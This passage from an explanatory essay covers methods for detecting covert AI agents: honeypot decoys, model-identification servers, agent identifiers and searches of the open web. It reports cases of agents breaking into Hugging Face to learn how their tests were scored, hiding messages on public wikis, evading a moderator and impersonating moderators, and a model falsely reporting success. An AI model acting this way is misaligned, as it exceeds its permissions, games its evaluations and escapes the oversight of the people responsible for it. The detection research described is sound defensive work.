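A test that wrongly flagged even one attempt in a million would have produced about 21 false detections, which is a serious problem when so few of the attempts came from agents. The made-up command is a good test because a script is very unlikely to run it by accident.

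The 14 potential agents may include the same agent counted more than once. The dashboard lists 14 attempts from seven internet addresses, and six of the attempts came from two addresses that differ only in their last digit. The three confirmed agents had three different addresses. The total number of attempts is also a poor guide to the number of attackers, since one address made more than 156,000 of them.

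The project has probably missed other agents because it covers a small part of the internet and mostly attracts attackers looking for easy targets. An agent can also recognize a decoy and leave. In a 2026 study that Pasquini and colleagues cite, an AI agent identified publicly available decoys 97% of the time when its instructions included clues for spotting them, and 19% without the clues.

Following a hidden instruction is evidence that a visitor is a language model, and following it quickly is evidence that it is acting autonomously, but neither is evidence that it has a goal. An agent that obeys by running "cat8193" has been distracted, and one that stuck firmly to its goal would ignore the instruction and escape detection. Evidence of a goal has to come from what the visitor does next, such as using a stolen password to reach another machine.

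### Decoys that require identification

Newer decoys avoid this problem by making identification part of the agent's task. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built one that seems to hold secret keys for electrical substations. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. To get the keys, a visitor must first name its language model, then write several short documents, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, which provide a sample of the model's writing.

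Agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs across three decoys, even without instructions to hide their identity. These were usually placeholders or names of models that were no longer available. The researchers therefore made the decoys reject common false names and took the first plausible name as the answer. If an agent gave no plausible name, they compared its writing with samples from known models.

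The test covered 15 language models carrying out seven kinds of attack. On the two decoys that collected writing, the combined method identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs, compared with 88% to 90% for the declared name alone and 36% to 54% for the writing alone.

Pasquini and colleagues also compared the decoy with a hidden instruction from earlier research. Five models gave their true names in 14 of 15 runs when the decoy required one, but in none of 30 runs with the hidden instruction. The agents recognized the instruction as an attempt to manipulate them, and some concluded that the server was a trap. They often still responded with a blank or false name, which could have revealed that a language model was present.

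The name an agent declares is not a reliable way to identify it if an attacker has prepared for the check. When researchers told six models to give a false name, the accuracy of identification by declared name fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of identification by writing fell only from 81% to 77%. The result for writing is encouraging, but the researchers already had samples from the same models doing the same kind of task, which might not be available for an unknown agent.

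They also tried to identify the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools. One decoy leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds, because harnesses differ in how long they wait before giving up. It also leaks three passwords in different formats, because some harnesses hide passwords in certain formats from the model. Using these and similar clues, they identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

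All of these tests used AI agents, so they show how well the decoys can tell one agent from another, but not how often they would misclassify a person or a script as an agent. A human attacker who wanted the keys could type in the name of a model and have a chatbot write the documents. A response to the decoys is therefore better evidence that a language model was involved than that it acted autonomously. A small trial on the open internet has recorded real attacks, including one by an agent that identified itself as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. The original tests included neither that model nor that harness.

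Amazon Web Services (AWS) recently caught an agent with a similar decoy, a fake MCP server with invented tools. Faisal (2026) describes the case in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, drawing on research that AWS published on 3 December. The agent asked for a list of the tools and took 348 milliseconds to pick the one that returned passwords for cloud services. Within ten seconds it had tried the passwords and opened a second connection. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, including setting up ways to keep its access, with almost no human help and no typing errors.

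The speed is strong evidence of autonomy. The choice of tool is weaker evidence that the visitor was a language model, since a script could also search the descriptions for words like "credentials". The best evidence of a goal is that the visitor used what it found to get further access. AWS could test this more directly by moving the passwords to a different tool, or by making the first set fail, and checking whether the visitor found another way in.

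The owner of the abandoned website could use the same idea by requiring a short written reason for every edit. A simple script would fail or enter the same text each time, while a person or an AI agent would write reasons that the owner could examine.

### Agent identifiers

Instead of tricking agents into revealing themselves, a website or company could require them to carry identification. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that hospitals, banks and other critical services should require an *agent identifier* from any outside agent that uses their systems. It would have three parts:

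- a permanent number for each agent, ideally with a digital signature that makes it hard to forge
- a description of the agent, including its model, its permissions and the people responsible for it
- a registry where others can check that the identifier is genuine and still valid

In one example, a hospital's agent that submits claims to an insurer starts asking for a patient's old insurance records, which its permissions don't cover. The insurer can block it, warn others about that particular agent and contact the hospital, which finds that a malicious prompt has hijacked it. The agent's description is useful here because the insurer can compare the agent's behaviour with the purpose the hospital stated in advance.

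An agent that carries no identifier is harder to deal with. Its lack of one is evidence only to the extent that other visitors do carry them:

likelihood ratio = P(no identifier | covert agent) ÷ P(no identifier | any other visitor)

Suppose covert agents never carry identifiers. If 95% of a website's other visitors also lack them, because they are people or ordinary programs, a covert agent is only 1.05 times as likely as another visitor to lack one. If a service deals almost entirely with registered agents, and only 2% of its legitimate requests lack an identifier, the ratio is 50. Identifiers therefore help most where nearly all legitimate visitors are registered agents. They would be of little help to the owner of a public website.

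Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that agents running on an attacker's own computers will mostly go unidentified. They see the main benefit of identifiers as indirect, because security teams that can recognize legitimate agents can spend more time on other traffic. A sudden change in the proportion of visitors without identifiers could also be a warning sign. But an agent that works through an ordinary web browser may look just like a person, and attackers could steal identifiers or keep switching between them.

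There is no common standard yet for identifying AI agents. Cloudflare, which protects many websites from attack, has a system that lets a website verify which organization runs an agent, but not which of that organization's agents is visiting.

A valid identifier shows that someone has registered an agent and accepted responsibility for it. The registration may state which language model the agent uses, but current systems are better at verifying who runs an agent than what it is. An identifier doesn't show whether a person is directing the agent at a given moment or whether the agent has a goal that the registration leaves out, and it would remain valid if the agent were hijacked.

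### People working with AI

Many cases fall between a person and an autonomous agent. A person might approve each step an agent proposes, or use a chatbot to write commands and then type them in. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest looking for pauses at important decisions, which could mean someone is reviewing the agent's work. This would be weak evidence by itself, since a slow model or a deliberate delay could cause the same pauses.

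If a person types in every command, the server's records may contain no trace of the AI. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) warns that AI assistance is invisible in the records of many attacks, so it is probably more common than any security company can prove. In one case, Sophos could establish that attackers had used AI only because they had left their development software on a device Sophos could examine. Pasquini and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified an attacker's model and harness from files the attacker had exposed by mistake. In both cases, the proof came from the attackers' files rather than from the effects of the attack.

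## Searches for covert AI activity

The abandoned website example closely resembles a real case. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 4 September 2026) describes about 18,000 posts that AI agents left on public wikis. Nearly 17,000 were on DseWiki, a German site for software developers that had been almost unused for years. The agents were doing timed tests in which they had to look up facts online, and they used the wiki to share answers. Their developers hadn't intended them to work together.

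### Working out where to look

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, then began searching for other agents that were active on the internet without permission. According to TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, they had no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems.

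The researchers tried several methods, and the one that worked started from what such agents would need. Agents that could read the web but weren't supposed to post on it would need sites whose software accepted their messages anyway. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that the researchers asked the language model Kimi K3 what kinds of software would meet this need, and its answer included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. When they asked for specific examples, the second wiki program Kimi listed was UseModWiki. DseWiki appears to run on a version of it.

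The researchers applied the intentional stance by assuming a goal and working out what behaviour to expect, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from observed behaviour. The assumed goal met Dennett's test for usefulness because it led to a discovery that nobody could easily have predicted from a mechanical description of the agents.

The method may also have worked because the agents had made the same choice as Kimi. In the forum discussion of *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, one reader suggests that each agent searched for a suitable site independently, and that DseWiki came early on all their lists because language models learn from much the same text. Willison suggests that the model may instead have learned about the wiki in training, so later agents already knew where to go. If the first explanation is right, asking a language model where to look works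 well only for finding agents that choose obvious places.

### Weighing the evidence from the wiki

A moderator had deleted many of the agents' pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. The table combines dates from Willison, TNW and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on a practice page of another wiki |
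| 24 May | Agents begin posting on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and removes them as spam |
| 16 June | A week of about 13,000 edits begins |
| 19 June | Agents notice the deletions and make backup copies |
| 21 June | Someone on OpenAI's network visits the wiki for the first time |
| 22 June | The edits stop |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last, short burst of edits on a different topic |
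| Late August | Von Arx and Slade Byrd find the posts |

DseWiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, but in the week from 16 June it received more than one a minute. Any anomaly score would have been very high, but it would not have distinguished AI agents from an ordinary spam program, which can also post thousands of times on a neglected site.

The moderator noticed the posts nine days after they began and took them for spam. This was a sensible guess because spam is common on old wikis, the first posts were long lists of links, and hardly anyone had heard of AI agents using a wiki as a secret message board. The text of the posts could still have revealed the agents, since spammers have no reason to post answers to research questions along with the sources.

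The deletions also unintentionally tested what the agents would defend. One agent noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, warned the others, and gave a backup page a name beginning with "ZZZ" so that the moderator would reach it last. This is good evidence of a goal, because a backup script would not have worked out the pattern and chosen a name to suit it. A person could have done this too, but not while also posting 77 times an hour, day and night, for a week.

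About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses. This is much weaker evidence of OpenAI's involvement than it may appear, because anyone can rent computers from Azure, and a spammer who did so might make every edit from there. Suppose OpenAI's agents would be ten times as likely as another operator's to use Azure. A single operator probably chose the provider for all 17,000 edits, so the likelihood ratio is about 10 for the whole set, not for each edit.

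The agents used more than 3,700 names. About half referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). These names are also weak evidence, because agents often give false names to decoy servers, and a person could have used OpenAI's name as a joke or to damage its reputation. A careful hoaxer would also have rented Azure computers, so even together, the names and addresses are weak evidence against a hoax.

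The stop on 22 June is harder to explain that way. The agents had been posting on DseWiki for about 30 days, so if they had stopped for an unrelated reason on a random day in that period, the chance of stopping the day after OpenAI's first visit would have been about 1 in 30. OpenAI might well have visited a site where strangers were using its name, but it couldn't have switched off another company's agents. The burst in July complicates this slightly because it shows that the stop was not final.

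TNW argues that the agents' behaviour is more convincing evidence than their names or addresses. That is right when the question is whether coordinated agents wrote the posts. But sharing answers and making backup pages doesn't reveal which company's agents they were. The stop is the best evidence of that.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers made an educated guess that OpenAI ran the agents, which OpenAI then confirmed. Other questions remain open because the researchers had only the posts. For example, they couldn't tell how many agents were behind the 3,700 names, since an agent can use several names or share one with other agents.

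### The volunteers' later finds

Other people began finding more sites within hours. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. In Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the work of six investigators or groups. Many of them looked for character strings that also appeared on DseWiki, or for posts about the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa.

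This is the two-stage test that the owner of the abandoned website could use. The posts on DseWiki provided the pattern, and the other sites provided new data to test it on. A matching random string of ten letters and digits is strong evidence because there are about 3.7 quadrillion such strings, so two sites would almost never share one by chance. A matching name like "OpenAIResearcher" is weaker evidence because several people could think of it independently. Copying is unlikely to explain either kind of match, since the posts date from before the report made the pattern public.

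Matching activity across sites can reveal evidence that would mean little on one site alone. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes close to 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. The teacher would have had little reason to suspect AI agents, but someone who had read the posts on DseWiki could recognize the edits as theirs.

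The searchers' counts differ:

| Searcher | Sites with apparent agent activity |
|---|---|
| Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer | at least 10 |
| Swarmchasers, a volunteer group | at least 14 |
| Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI | 18 |
| Nightingale, counting only sites missing from its first report | 23 |

No one has established how many of these finds are genuine. Most of Swarmchasers' finds are only a handful of posts. Axios says much of the evidence has not been independently confirmed, and Reuters couldn't verify every claim. Volunteers haven't traced most of the new sites to any company. OpenAI has confirmed the activity on DseWiki and acknowledged, in a statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that its agents "wrote to several internet sites".

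Von Arx told Reuters that "we have no idea how much is out there". The overlap between the lists could provide a rough estimate. Biologists use a similar method to count fish: they mark some, release them and see how many of the next catch have marks. If two searchers work independently and every site is equally easy to find, then:

total number of sites ≈ (sites on first list × sites on second list) ÷ sites on both lists

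Suppose one list has 18 sites, another has 23, and 12 appear on both. The estimate is 18 × 23 ÷ 12, or about 35 sites, of which the two searchers together have found 29. But these searchers used similar methods and read each other's results, so their lists would overlap more than independent ones and the estimate would be too low. The formula also can't account for sites that neither method could find.

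### Traces that may not be messages

An agent can leave a trace on a website without meaning to send a message. According to Nolan, agents requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. A public statistics page recorded the requests, which included the agents' searches for FBI crime data and someone's access key. The record being public doesn't mean the agents wanted anyone to read it. A reader of the forum version of the wiki report points out that if a server publishes its log, every visit changes that log, even when the visitor only wants to read something.

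A log that records every request automatically will include a request whether or not the agent meant it as a message. The request's presence in the log therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of the agent's purpose. The number of requests is more informative. Nobody needs to read one news page tens of thousands of times, so the agents were probably using its address for something else, though not necessarily to communicate with each other.

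The same doubt applies to link shorteners, services that replace a long web address with a short one. Reuters lists two university-run shorteners among the sites most investigators identified. A forum reader listed several short links created on 18 June through Vanderbilt's service, some of which led to public data. An agent might create such a link to share a source with others or only for its own use.

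An observer could distinguish these cases by checking whether other agents opened the links soon afterwards, as they should have if the links were messages. The wording of a trace can also help. A warning on DseWiki included the words "If this page vanishes, try", which make sense only if the writer expected a reader. A search for crime figures, however, would look the same whether or not anyone else saw it.

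If some of the traces have a harmless explanation, the agents' activity was still unauthorized, but some of the 10 to 23 sites were not message boards. Counting those sites as message boards would then exaggerate how much the agents coordinated.

### What an AI company can see

The company that provides a model has a record of an agent's instructions and actions, while outside searchers have to find the agent's traces. Anthropic used such records in September 2025 to uncover an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. After noticing suspicious activity, Anthropic investigated for ten days, closed the accounts it identified and warned the affected organizations. It concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state was sponsoring the group.

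Anthropic's report that November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes how the group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations and broke into a few of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions for each target. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no person could have done.

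This case was covert in a different way from the wiki. The people running the agent knew what it was doing, but the organizations they attacked and Anthropic, which provided the model, did not. Each target could see only the part of the campaign aimed at it, but Anthropic could compare activity across targets and read the operators' requests. Anthropic published few details about what first made it suspicious, so outsiders can't estimate how many similar campaigns it would miss.

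Investigators need to check what an agent writes against what it does, because even complete records can mislead if they include false claims by the agent. Claude sometimes told its operators it had obtained passwords that turned out not to work, and the agents on DseWiki impersonated the site's moderators.

TNW argues that no automated monitoring caught the activity on the wiki, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had discovered such incidents only through manual audits and outside researchers. Anthropic, for example, audited 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI's first incident became public. The public evidence does not establish the claim about the wiki, because it shows only that outsiders were the first to tell the public. An automated alert could have led a person at OpenAI to visit an obscure German website on 21 June.

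Outsiders depend on companies to disclose what their records contain. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. These disclosures are voluntary, so the number of reports depends on OpenAI's decisions as well as its models' behaviour.

### Counting incidents in shared transcripts

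Users can also notice an AI system misbehaving and post the conversation online. *Scheming in the Wild*, a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, is based on such posts. According to oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, the report covers 698 incidents from more than 180,000 transcripts that people shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and the number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over that period. In these incidents, AI systems deceived people or acted outside their instructions.

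This is about one incident for every 260 transcripts, but the transcripts are not a representative sample, because people are more likely to post a strange conversation than an ordinary one. Suppose that users post 1 in 100 of the conversations in which they notice scheming and 1 in 100,000 of the others. Noticed scheming would then be about 1,000 times as common among posted conversations as among all conversations, so its rate among all conversations would be about 1 in 260,000.

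AI systems may have become more deceptive, but the rise could also have come from people using agents more or becoming more interested in posting about them. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know how many agent sessions there were each month and roughly how people's willingness to post had changed. A steady sample of sessions would make both unnecessary, but only AI companies could easily collect one.

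Shared transcripts also leave out any deception that fooled the user. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public incident data excludes useful but sensitive information, such as an agent's written reasoning and its browser history. Without these, it can be hard to tell whether a system lied or made a mistake. The 698 cases are therefore best used as examples of what can happen, and the more surprising ones are worth investigating further.

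### Checking outside inferences against internal records

The Hugging Face break-in lets us compare what a victim could infer with what internal records later revealed. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion. It had seen tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, including the theft of passwords and other credentials. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were until OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI had not known at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

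OpenAI then gave records of the agents' activity to investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Redwood Research reported that there were more than 70,000 messages and files and that 700 agents joined the attack. The investigators also found several smaller channels, at least two of them on the open internet.

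Hugging Face was therefore right that the attacker was autonomous, but it would have had much more trouble working out the goal. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI was scoring their test. The stolen credentials were a means to that end, which lay inside OpenAI, where Hugging Face couldn't see it. Someone who saw only the break-in would naturally suppose that the agents wanted the credentials themselves, or the data those credentials protected. MEG has the same difficulty in separating means from ends.

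METR's investigators noted that the internal records they had were incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts in mid-August. Their review covered only 7 to 13 July. Nolan points out that it therefore left out a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week. OpenAI also set the terms of the review and gave the investigators only a few days at its offices.

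David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for future access, which could affect how hard they press the company. METR and Redwood took no payment for the review, and METR credited OpenAI with sharing more data when asked. Krueger's concern still matters for detection because, if a company chooses which week investigators may examine, a report that mentions no other incidents is weak evidence that there were none.

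Nobody outside OpenAI has published a comparable check of the wiki case. OpenAI confirmed whose agents they were, but outside researchers would need to see the agents' instructions and reasoning to find out why the agents began using the wiki and whether they had also used sites that nobody has found.

### Which agents the searches can find

The agents on the wikis had written down their goal, so the people who searched the wikis didn't need to calculate a likelihood ratio or use inverse reinforcement learning to work it out. The agents posted answers, asked for help and explained what they were doing in ordinary language. Half of them used names that pointed to OpenAI, and they weren't hiding their affiliation, according to TNW's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. Even so, outside researchers took about three months to find them.

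Searches for covert AI agents can produce a *selection effect*, because the agents that are easiest to find may differ from the rest. Suppose that 1% of covert groups of agents write openly, and that searchers find half of those but only 1 in 1,000 of the others. Out of 100,000 groups, searchers would find 500 that write openly and 99 that don't. Groups that write openly would then make up more than four-fifths of the known cases but only 1% of all groups.

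For the same reason, failing to find a quiet group is very weak evidence that none exists. If a search has a 1 in 1,000 chance of detecting the group, it has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing when the group exists and is certain to find nothing when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.999, so the result leaves the observer's opinion almost unchanged. This doesn't make quiet groups likely, and an observer would need some other reason to believe one exists.

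Searching for the names and phrases from DseWiki makes the selection effect stronger. It is a good way to find more posts by the same agents, but it would miss a group of agents from another company that used different names, encrypted its messages or hid them in ordinary-looking text. Timing tests like the one on Moltbook don't depend on readable text, but they have other serious problems.

The other routes find different kinds of activity. Hugging Face noticed agents that broke into its systems, and Anthropic noticed people using its own model for attacks. Users post transcripts of behaviour they happened to see. An agent running on a private computer and making occasional, plausible edits to old websites could escape detection by any of these routes.

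Half of the accounts on DseWiki had names that didn't refer to OpenAI, and these provide a little evidence about less obvious agents. Searchers found them because they had posted alongside the accounts that did refer to it. If every account had used an ordinary name and posted only links, the moderator might never have changed the judgment that they were spam.

One forum reader suggested searching the internet regularly, partly to save evidence before agents or site owners delete it. Repeating the same search would also help show whether covert activity was increasing, because a change in the number of finds couldn't be due to a change in method. The searchers could estimate how much they were missing by setting up their own websites, having test agents leave different kinds of traces there, and counting how many of those traces the search found.
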